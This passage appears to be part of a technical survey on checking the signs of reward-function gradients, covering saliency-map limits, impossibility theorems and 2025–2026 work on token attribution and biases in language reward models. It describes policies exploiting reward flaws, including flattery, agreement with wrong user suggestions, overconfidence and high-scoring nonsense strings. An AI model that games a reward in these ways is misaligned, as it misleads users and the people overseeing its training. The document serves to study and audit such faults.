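Averaging input gradients over noisy copies of the input doesn't help when the reward is an exact step function, because every gradient in the average is zero. Averaging the output over the noise and then differentiating does give a useful gradient. For example, suppose the reward is 1 when a fingertip is within 5 cm of its target and 0 otherwise. If the fingertip is 6 cm away and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the averaged reward is 0.31 and falls by about 0.18 per extra centimetre. For a continuous network, the two procedures agree, given enough samples.

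Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad for a different problem. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel while gradually changing a photograph into a noisy copy that looked identical. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the clearest maps and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They had no correct maps to compare with, and they accepted that the speckle in a plain gradient map might faithfully describe the network.

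Fifty samples may be too few for a sign check. The earlier ripple of $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ on a reward makes the derivative swing by up to 10 in either direction. If the noise covers many ripples, averaging 50 gradients leaves a typical error of about 1, and reducing that to 0.1 takes about 5,000 gradients. Changing $x$ by 0.01 and dividing the change in reward by 0.01 takes two evaluations of the reward, and the ripple adds an error of at most 0.2.

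Smoothing can also move the point where the gradient changes sign. Suppose a reward rises by 1 per metre as the spoon approaches the mouth and falls by 3 per metre once the spoon is behind it. With the spoon 2 cm in front and noise of 5 cm, about a third of the samples land behind the mouth, and the average derivative is −0.38 instead of +1.

Adding noise can also create impossible inputs. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that SmoothGrad samples values outside the valid input range, and estimates that this introduces as much as 12.62% noise into SmoothGrad's maps. In a robot reward function, adding independent noise to each input could push a joint angle past its limit, or change the input for the difference between the spoon and mouth positions without changing either position.

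### A machine with a known mechanism

Maier and colleagues tested a form of smoothing on their differentiable Atari console. In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick right moves the player's cannon right. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number of columns. A small enough change in the joystick signal doesn't alter that number, so the plain gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero. A saliency map made from this gradient would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the screen.

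To recover a gradient, they used a sampler that spreads the cannon's position over neighbouring columns. The resulting map had all its weight on the cannon. They also differentiated the cannon's rightward movement with respect to each joystick direction, and got +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down. These signs match the console's known wiring.

The sizes of the gradients are less meaningful. Elsewhere in the console, Maier and colleagues replaced yes-or-no decisions with a gate of adjustable sharpness, used only for computing gradients. They describe the resulting gradients as surrogates for the machine's real derivatives. In one example, the gradient's relative strength was 0.53 at a sharpness of 2, 1.00 at 6 and 0.15 at 20, although the picture on the screen was the same each time.

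Maier and colleagues also knew where the discontinuity was and put the sampler there. Someone checking a trained reward usually won't know this, but can look for inputs that are discrete by design, such as a contact sensor that reads 0 or 1, and switch their values instead of differentiating with respect to them. Maier and colleagues haven't yet used the console to rank attribution methods.

### Highlights in the wrong place

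People often assume that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption. They ranked each image's pixels by gradient size, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption holds, the first network should be more accurate.

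The ranking was more accurate for small networks trained on pictures of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, it was mostly no better than random. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when the new networks saw less than 40% of the pixels, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy than the highest-ranked ones.

A retrained network may use different cues from the original, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image contained a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, one above the other in random order. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted both halves of the image. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*,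 because the map of one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

They proved a version of this result for inputs made of several blocks, where the signal is always in one block from the first half and the second half contains only noise. For an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the rest.

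A simple sum shows why this can happen. Suppose one of five slots holds +1 or −1, the others hold 0, and the task is to report the sign. The function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ is always right, and its gradient is 1 in every slot. That gradient is correct, because raising an empty slot would raise the output just as much as raising the full one. The gradient shows which inputs could change the output, though people tend to read it as showing which inputs produced the output.

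For a reward function, it is often more useful to know what could change the output, because an agent will look for anything that raises it. In the theorem, the gradient is also zero on the blocks that never carry a signal, as one would want for distractors. Feature leakage should be less of a problem for inputs with a fixed meaning, such as joint speed, than for camera images in which objects move.

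Shah and colleagues found that when networks were trained to resist small adversarial changes to their inputs, their input gradients highlighted only the digit and did much better in the pixel-ranking tests. Such training could help someone about to train a reward function, but it can't improve the map of an existing one. All of these tests examine only the size of the gradient, not its sign.

### Spurious features nobody suspects

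Tien and colleagues already knew how the robot had failed in the feeding task when they looked at the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same tag, pattern or blur to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

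The first tests used images that contained the tag. For dog photographs, the faulty network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. The normal network's maps scored 0.76, even though that network ignored the tag. On the hand X-rays, the faulty network scored 0.65 and the normal network 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

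Adebayo and colleagues then tested images without the tag, as a user would if they didn't suspect the tag. On the hand X-rays, the faulty and normal networks' gradient maps had a similarity of 0.37. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown fault. By their own rule of thumb, 0.37 is weak similarity, so the maps differed, but no one could tell from the difference alone that the cause was a hospital tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some explanation methods.

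Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
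|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Only people given both a warning and a test of the named concept rejected the model.

Named inputs remove part of this difficulty. Joint speed, for example, has its own row in the map even if no one suspects that it affects the reward, and an unexpected derivative in that row is easier to notice than a few bright pixels. Choosing which states to examine is still a problem, as it was in the feeding task.

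### Changing the map without changing the output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. The network's output stayed about the same, but its saliency map changed into a picture the researchers had chosen. In one case, the new map showed text saying that the explanation had been manipulated. They relate this effect to the geometry of the network and derive an upper limit on how far a map can change.

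Even a correct reward can have a gradient that changes sign between nearby states, since the derivative of $-|d_y|$ flips from +1 to −1 at the mouth. A sign check is therefore worth repeating at several nearby states.

Anders and colleagues kept the images the same and changed the network. They trained the new network $\tilde g$ to match both the outputs of the original $g$ and a target map $h^t$:

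$$\mathcal L = \sum_i \lVert g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma\sum_i \lVert \nabla\tilde g(x_i) - h^t\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the map counts relative to the outputs. The new network produced the target map on test images as well as training images.

By their theorem, if the data can vary in only $d$ of $D$ directions, some network has the same outputs on all the data and a map whose mean squared error from the target is at most $d/D$, with derivatives scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For images of 1,024 pixels that vary in ten directions, this bound is about 0.01, so almost the whole map can be chosen freely. For a robot reward whose 40 inputs can vary in 30 directions, it is 0.75, which guarantees very little. However, a dishonest developer may only need to hide one derivative, as in the bank's loan model. Srinivas and Fleuret change a classifier's map by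 adding the same function to every logit, which requires no such condition on the data.

### Impossibility theorems

The strongest negative results concern integrated gradients and similar methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's attribution depends only on the function for that input. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

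Completeness alone can hide the direction of an effect. Take these two rewards with a single input:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x\le 0.5,\\ 2-x & \text{if } x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ are both 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so with a baseline of 0, both have an attribution of 1 at $x=1$. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some function has both. The proof fixes the function near the input and adjusts it further away until the attribution reaches the chosen value. It requires a baseline that puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input, and a class of functions that includes enough piecewise linear ones. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

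This limits how well anyone can use such an attribution to guess whether a reward rises or falls with an input. If they correctly identify at least a share $p$ of the rising functions in the worst case, they can guarantee correctly identifying at most a share $1-p$ of the falling ones, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the simple family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, because training might never produce the awkward functions the proof relies on. With a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ differs in sign from the derivative between 25% and 50% of the time.

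They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether each method could predict the direction and strength of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near an input, did much better than guessing on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

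A robot reward with a few dozen named inputs is more like the tabular datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on those datasets are simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to the effects of larger input changes. They add that nobody can know in advance whether a method will work on a given task without strong additional knowledge.

### The local question

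The theorems don't apply to the plain gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to the inputs, the gradient perfectly distinguishes inputs that affect the output from inputs that don't, while complete and linear methods may do no better than chance. The best defence of gradient maps is that they are correct on this narrow question. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the gradient depends only on the function a network computes, so two networks with identical outputs for all inputs have identical gradients. Some rival methods, including DeepLift, lack this property.

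Even the zero gradient in Space Invaders was correct locally, since a tiny change in the joystick signal doesn't move the cannon. But how small a change must be for the gradient to predict its effect accurately depends on the network. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exact only up to the nearest boundary between linear pieces, and an agent's next step may go well beyond that boundary.

Replacing the gradient with a smoother method can cause errors where signs reverse. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that attributions which vary continuously with the input can fail near a point where the correct direction switches. SmoothGrad had this problem 2 cm from the mouth.

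For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the network many times. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input. To find out whether changing an input by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$, one can try $n$ random changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

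With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five evaluations detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs changed together, so detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 evaluations for ten inputs. Testing the ten inputs one at a time takes only 50 evaluations but misses effects that appear only when several inputs change at once.

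One can also attribute the output to groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. In the feeding reward, the spoon's position and its difference from the mouth's position would be a natural group.

*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) raises a further question about what counts as a small change. It compares classifiers built with different measures of distance between data points. Classifiers with similar accuracy could have different explanations, and the paper recommends that researchers report which measure they used. Its explanations come from perturbing the data, so the result applies only indirectly to gradients.

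The direction in which a reward rises fastest depends on the distance measure, although the sign of a single partial derivative doesn't, because only one input changes. Suppose a reward has derivatives of 1 and 0.2 with respect to two inputs that have equal variance and a correlation of −0.5 in the training data. If we measure a change by how unusual it is in that data, the reward rises fastest in the direction (0.9, −0.3). An agent with a penalty for unusual states could therefore lower the second input even though the reward's derivative with respect to it is positive.

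## Gradients of language reward models, 2025–2026

A language reward model reads a prompt and a response as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone testing the model can't change a token slightly and can only delete it or swap it for another.

Gradients still exist because the model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Everything after the lookup is differentiable, so the backward pass gives a derivative for every number in every embedding. With 4,096 numbers per token, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, a 500-token response has about two million derivatives.

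These numbers have no individual meanings, so nobody can say what sign any one derivative should have. Researchers usually reduce them to one value per token. They may take the length of the gradient vector, which measures sensitivity but has no sign, or multiply the gradient by a displacement, such as the difference between two tokens' embeddings. The second method gives a signed value, but the sign applies only to that particular replacement. For example, "good" might raise the reward compared with "adequate" and lower it compared with "excellent".

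There is also no formula for the true reward of a helpful answer, but people can say how some changes should affect the reward. For instance, padding a correct answer shouldn't make it score lower than a wrong one.

Several papers from 2026 compute these gradients to train language models, not to audit rewards. A common training method, GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an *advantage*, which is the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's spread. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so training on a good response also reinforces any bad sentence in it. Token-level attributions could direct the learning to the tokens responsible for the reward. Some of these papers also compare signed gradients with unsigned ones, which provides useful evidence for planning a sign check.

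### Estimating the effect of removing a token

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define a token's influence as the drop in reward when a "null" token with little meaning replaces it. If $E$ is the list of all the embeddings and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the influence is

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

Measuring this exactly takes one extra forward pass per token. To avoid that, they treat the reward as a straight line between the real token and the null token $e_\varnothing$:

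$$R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx R(E) + \nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_\varnothing - e_i).$$

Subtracting this from $R(E)$ gives the estimate

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i - e_\varnothing),$$

which needs only one forward and one backward pass for the whole response.

The two embeddings are far enough apart that the gradient estimate can have the wrong sign. Suppose the reward along the line from the null token ($t=0$) to the real one ($t=1$) is $4t - 3t^2$. The real token raises the reward from 0 to 1, so its influence is $+1$, but the slope at $t=1$ gives an estimate of $-2$.

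The choice of null token also affects the estimate, much like the choice of baseline in integrated gradients. For example, with two-dimensional embeddings, a gradient of $(2,-1)$ and a token at $(0.5, 1)$, the estimated influence is 0 if the null token is at $(0,0)$, +1 if it is at $(0,1)$ and −1 if it is at $(1,1)$. The three estimates are consistent because each describes a different replacement.

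Wu and colleagues applied the method to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. If a step has reward $R_s$, each token in it receives

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|},$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. This uses only the size of the influence. They also tried a signed version, $R_s + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(I_i)\,w_i|R_s|$.

The two versions differ most in bad steps. Suppose a step has a reward of −1 and two tokens with influences of +0.3 and −0.1. The signed version gives the tokens −0.625 and −1.125. The unsigned version gives them −1.375 and −1.125, so it gives the larger penalty to the token estimated to raise the step's reward.

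The unsigned version nevertheless trained the better model. These are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Rewards used in training | Null token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | none | 48.0% |
| Final answer and steps | none | 50.6% |
| Final answer, steps and signed token rewards | padding token | 52.6% |
| Final answer, steps and unsigned token rewards | padding token | 53.8% |
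| Same | average of the vocabulary | 52.5% |
| Same | all zeros | 51.4% |
| Same | token that ends a chat turn | 50.3% |

With the end-of-turn token, the token rewards did slightly worse than the step scores alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that inserting this token adds information instead of removing it, because it signals a finished response, which is part of what the reward model scores. The all-zero and average embeddings are artificial inputs that the model was not trained on.

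They suspect that the signed version did worse because the positive and negative terms in a step don't balance. The straight-line estimate may also often get the sign wrong, in which case its size would still identify the important tokens but its sign would add errors. Separating these explanations would require making the replacements and comparing the measured influences with the estimates, which the paper doesn't do. It also doesn't report how much these results vary between training runs, so part of the 1.2-point gap may be chance.

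### Comparing a token with its alternatives

In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the question is what happens to the reward if the policy becomes more likely to write a given token. Raising one token's probability lowers the others', so the natural comparison is with what the policy might have written instead. Let $p_t(b)$ be the policy's probability of token $b$ at position $t$, and $W_b$ that token's embedding in the reward model. The estimated advantage of $b$ over the policy's average choice is

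$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t}R\cdot\Bigl(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c)\,W_c\Bigr).$$

For the token actually written, this is the estimate of Wu and colleagues with the policy's average embedding as the null token.

Hu and colleagues then compute how much the reward should change when training pushes up the probability of the written token $a_t$:

$$d_t = \frac{p_t(a_t)\,\bigl(1-p_t(a_t)\bigr)\,C_t(a_t) - \sum_{b\ne a_t} p_t(b)^2\,C_t(b)}{\sigma},$$

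where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards in the group. The second term appears because the other probabilities have to change too.

With only two possible tokens, the formula reduces to $2p(1-p)^2\Delta/\sigma$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave the token it wrote and $\Delta$ is how much the gradient favours that token over the other. If $\Delta = \sigma$, this is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but 0.0002 at $p = 0.99$. A token that the policy was almost certain to write therefore gets almost no credit, however strongly the reward depends on it. That makes sense for training, since the policy has little left to change there. But a display of $d_t$ partly reflects the policy, so it shouldn't be read as a saliency map of the reward.

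The weight on each of the $T$ tokens is

$$w_t = T\,\mathrm{softmax}_t(A\,d/\tau),$$

where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\tau$ is a temperature that keeps the weights between ¼ and 4. In a good response, learning concentrates on tokens with high $d_t$. In a bad response, $A$ is negative and learning concentrates on tokens with low $d_t$. One response named Google as the answer to a riddle that didn't contain enough clues, and the method put extra weight on suppressing the word "Google".

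The method had a higher average than GRPO on all four measures in two model families, whether training started from the base or the instruction-tuned version, but the gains varied a lot. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of a reference model, the win rate for the Qwen3-14B base model rose from 37.4% to 49.6%. For the instruction-tuned version it rose from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 1.6 points across three training runs.

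The ablations on the base model are more useful for judging the role of the sign:

| Training method | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.00% | 3.15% |
| GRPO | 37.39% | 28.49% |
| Full method | 49.57% | 39.31% |
| Same weights, shuffled among tokens | 32.62% | 26.99% |
| Gradient lengths without the angle | 1.53% | 1.23% |
| Method of Wu and colleagues | 36.40% | 29.68% |

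Shuffling is a good control because it keeps the same weights and changes only which tokens get them. Training with shuffled weights did worse than training with equal weights, so the gain depends on which tokens get which weights.

The collapse in the fifth row is weaker evidence for the sign than it looks, because the comparison isn't fair. In that variant, Hu and colleagues replaced $d_t$ with a product of two vector lengths, which is never negative, and still multiplied it by $A$. As a result, the largest weights in a bad response went to the tokens with the smallest gradients. Wu and colleagues' unsigned version doesn't have this problem, since it emphasises influential tokens in both good and bad steps.

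Seven people also chose the best of four responses to each of 120 prompts. The full method won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 16.7% and Wu and colleagues' method 15%. Wu and colleagues designed their method for reward models that score each step, but here it had only one score per response. Its lack of improvement over GRPO therefore doesn't contradict its results in mathematics.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the gain their formula predicted with the gain from an actual update of the policy's parameters. The rank correlation over 100 batches was 0.62. But they calculated the gain from the update using a gradient too, without generating and scoring new responses. The result supports their simplification of treating each token position separately, but does not show whether the gradient predicts real changes in reward.

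### Differentiating a judge's verdict

Some training methods use an ordinary language model as a judge in place of a reward model. The judge reads a response and a criterion, such as whether the response recommends seeing a doctor, and answers true or false. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, differentiate the log-probability of that verdict $z$:

$$b_t = e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, o, c),$$

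where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the response and $c$ the criterion. This is again the null-token estimate, with the all-zero embedding as the null token. A softmax over the $b_t$ then divides the reward for meeting the criterion among the tokens. Softmax shares are always positive, so a token that counted against the verdict gets a small share of the reward instead of a penalty.

The signed version was compared with two unsigned versions, one using the sum of the absolute derivatives and the other the length of the gradient vector. With a small Qwen model on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the signed version scored 44.5 and the unsigned ones 38.7 and 38.0. On ResearchQA, which covers academic questions, the signed version had no such advantage, scoring 55.0 against 55.6 and 54.9.

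The paper's ablation table makes the unsigned versions look better than they were. Its row for ordinary GRPO repeats the untrained model's scores, including 32.2 on HealthBench, whereas the main results give 39.5 for GRPO. By the correct figures, the unsigned versions did worse than GRPO on two of the four benchmarks and better on the other two.

The judge was a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter copy of the model being trained. Replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. Either the small judge's gradients were already good enough, or the training doesn't depend much on how good they are.

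### Why better training isn't proof

An attribution is faithful if it predicts what happens to the reward when someone actually changes the token. The three papers measure training instead, and they don't agree about the sign:

| Paper and measure | Equal credit for all tokens | Unsigned | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 48.0 | 53.8 | 52.6 |
| Hu and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 37.4 | 1.5 | 49.6 |
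| Zhang and colleagues, HealthBench | 39.5 | 38.0–38.7 | 44.5 |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the methods turn attributions into rewards in different ways. This conversion step also makes the scores weak evidence of faithfulness. In the first row, a rule that can penalize a helpful token more than a harmful one trained the best model.

A faithful attribution can also make training worse. If a reward model favours flattery, an accurate map will assign high credit to the flattering words, and a policy trained on the map will flatter more. An inaccurate map that spread the credit over other words might do less damage. For an audit, the accurate map is better because it would reveal the fault.

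A simple way to test faithfulness directly is to replace each token with the null token, score the altered response, and report how often the estimated influence has the right sign. A 500-token response takes 500 extra forward passes, which is too slow for every response in a training run but fast enough for an audit of a few hundred.

Replacing a token with a null token and measuring the change in reward can also mislead. If a response apologises twice and the reward model penalises any apology, removing only one may not change the reward, even though removing both would raise it. A null token in the middle of a response also makes it an unusual input, which may cause part of the measured change.

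### Attribution to internal components

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, describes a software library for directly comparing attribution with replacement for the internal parts of language reward models. Nadaf tests it on two widely used models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM.

Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has two components, an attention block that moves information between tokens and an MLP that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total $h$. In Skywork, the reward is $w\cdot h + b$ for fixed weights $w$, so it splits exactly into one term per component, and that term is the component's attribution. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives, and the library uses the average of their weights.

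For the intervention, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response but replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response. The test then compared the sizes of the 64 attributions with the sizes of the 64 changes in reward:

| Type of preference pair | Rank correlation, Skywork | Rank correlation, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
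| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, at 5.60, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP changed the reward by 30.31.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the attribution leaves out a component's effect through later components. Suppose one component adds 1 to the total, and a later component takes that 1 as input and adds 3. Their attributions are 1 and 3. But setting the first output to zero removes 4, while setting the second to zero removes only 3, so the ranking reverses. A gradient includes the indirect effect, so the derivative of the total with respect to the first component's output is 4.

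The experiment therefore doesn't test input gradients, and it provides no evidence about signs because it compares absolute values. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of responses, as Nadaf acknowledges. The experiment still gives reason for caution about a common inference in interpretability, that the reward depends most on the components with the largest terms.

### Scoring every one-token answer

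If responses are short enough, researchers can find out what a reward model prefers without gradients, by scoring every possible response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models a prompt asking, in one word, what the greatest thing ever is, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the response. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

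They also asked about the best thing and the worst thing. Positive words should score higher as answers to the first question and negative words as answers to the second, a sign reversal like the one at the patient's mouth. Using published lists that rate words by emotional tone, they found that the average response did reverse.

The reversal was only partial, however. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and evasive answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when scoring answers about the best thing, but only five distinguished more sharply among negative words when scoring answers about the worst thing.

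Christian and colleagues also tested word frequency, which shouldn't affect whether a word is a good answer. After adjusting for emotional tone, they found that more common words scored significantly higher in two models when the question asked for the best thing, in five when it asked for the greatest and in eight when it asked for the worst. They suspect that this preference comes from the language models that the reward models were built on.

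They compared the scores with human rankings of about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors choose between pairs. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers say the names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses of safety data, so the models learned to penalise the names themselves. The visitors aren't a representative sample, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

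There are too many possible longer responses to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to guide a search. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to choose token swaps that might raise the reward, then scores the candidates with the reward model. Because of this scoring, a misleading gradient can slow the search without producing a false result. For one model, "LOVE" was the highest-scoring single token for the greatest thing, at 4.56. The search found that surrounding it with double asterisks, which usually mark bold text, raised the score to 9.05.

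The same search produced high-scoring strings that no person would write, such as an ungrammatical mixture of praise, asterisks and congratulations. A policy might never produce these strings, because training also penalises departures from ordinary text.

### Edits with a known expected direction

Tests of emotional tone in one-word answers do not closely reflect how people use these models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) edited answers to questions with known solutions and measured whether the reward moved in the right direction. They tested five reward models, including one that led a major benchmark.

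Their test of hedging has a particularly clear expected sign. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty. A reward model that is able to answer the question should give

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I).$$

Hedging should therefore lower the reward of a correct answer and raise that of an incorrect one. The edit added a fixed phrase before the answer, so it avoided the accidental changes that Reber and colleagues found when a language model rewrites a text.

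All five models got the second sign wrong, preferring an incorrect answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. They also penalised hedging in correct answers so heavily that accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when only the correct answer was hedged. A test using only correct answers would have shown the expected sign and missed the error, just as a map of the feeding reward looks right if it is checked only in front of the patient's face.

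The models made opposite mistakes about length. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, had a language model write longer versions, and paired both versions with the same wrong answers. A reward model should choose the correct solution equally often whether it is long or short. An older model based on DeBERTa chose it much more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was long. An auditor who expected every reward model to favour length would have looked for the wrong sign in these newer models.

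The third test measured agreement with the user. The researchers kept only questions the reward model could answer correctly, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the undetermined prompt term can't explain the result.

Fein and colleagues tried to repair the biases at the model's last layer. They averaged the internal activations $h$ for hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct ones, and scaled the difference to a vector $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation:

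$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the reward is $w\cdot h + b$, this is the same as replacing the weights $w$ with $w - (w\cdot p)\,p$. The derivative of the reward along $p$ is then zero for every prompt and response.

This repair greatly reduced the penalty on hedging, and average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. After a similar repair for length, accuracy was 69.3%. But a derivative of zero isn't always the right target. In a related test, the researchers attached labels of low, medium or high confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model preferred and whether that model could answer correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose response to confidence had been sensible. For agreement with the user, no setting reduced the preference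 for wrong suggestions without making something else worse, such as agreement with correct ones.

### A correct derivative and a new bias

Removing one bias from the reward can create another in the policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a standard reward model, then repeated the training with a length penalty. The penalty made responses shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

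A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen without any change in how the reward responds to confidence. Suppose the reward is $L + 0.5\,C$, where $L$ is length and $C$ is confidence, both measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy they follow a normal distribution with a correlation of −0.5, because longer answers tend to include more caveats. Training with a penalty for departing from that policy multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{R}$, if the penalty has strength 1. For a normal distribution, the averages then move as follows:

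| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $L + 0.5\,C$ | $1 - 0.5\times0.5 = +0.75$ | $0.5 - 0.5\times1 = 0$ |
| $0.5\,C$ | $-0.5\times0.5 = -0.25$ | $+0.5$ |

The derivative with respect to confidence is 0.5 in both rows. In the first row, the reward for length happened to cancel the effect of the reward for confidence. Removing the length term correctly makes the derivative for length zero, but the policy becomes overconfident. A sign check could have found the positive derivative on confidence before the repair, but someone who then looked at the policy would have seen no overconfidence and might have dismissed the finding as harmless.

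Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that successful repairs, repairs that shift the bias to another feature, and repairs that make the true reward worse can all produce identical scores on a fixed set of test responses, even if the tester knows each response's true reward. To tell them apart, the tester has to examine responses from a policy optimised for the repaired reward and measure several features besides the repaired one. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to do this. They recommend testing each repair with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside accuracy.
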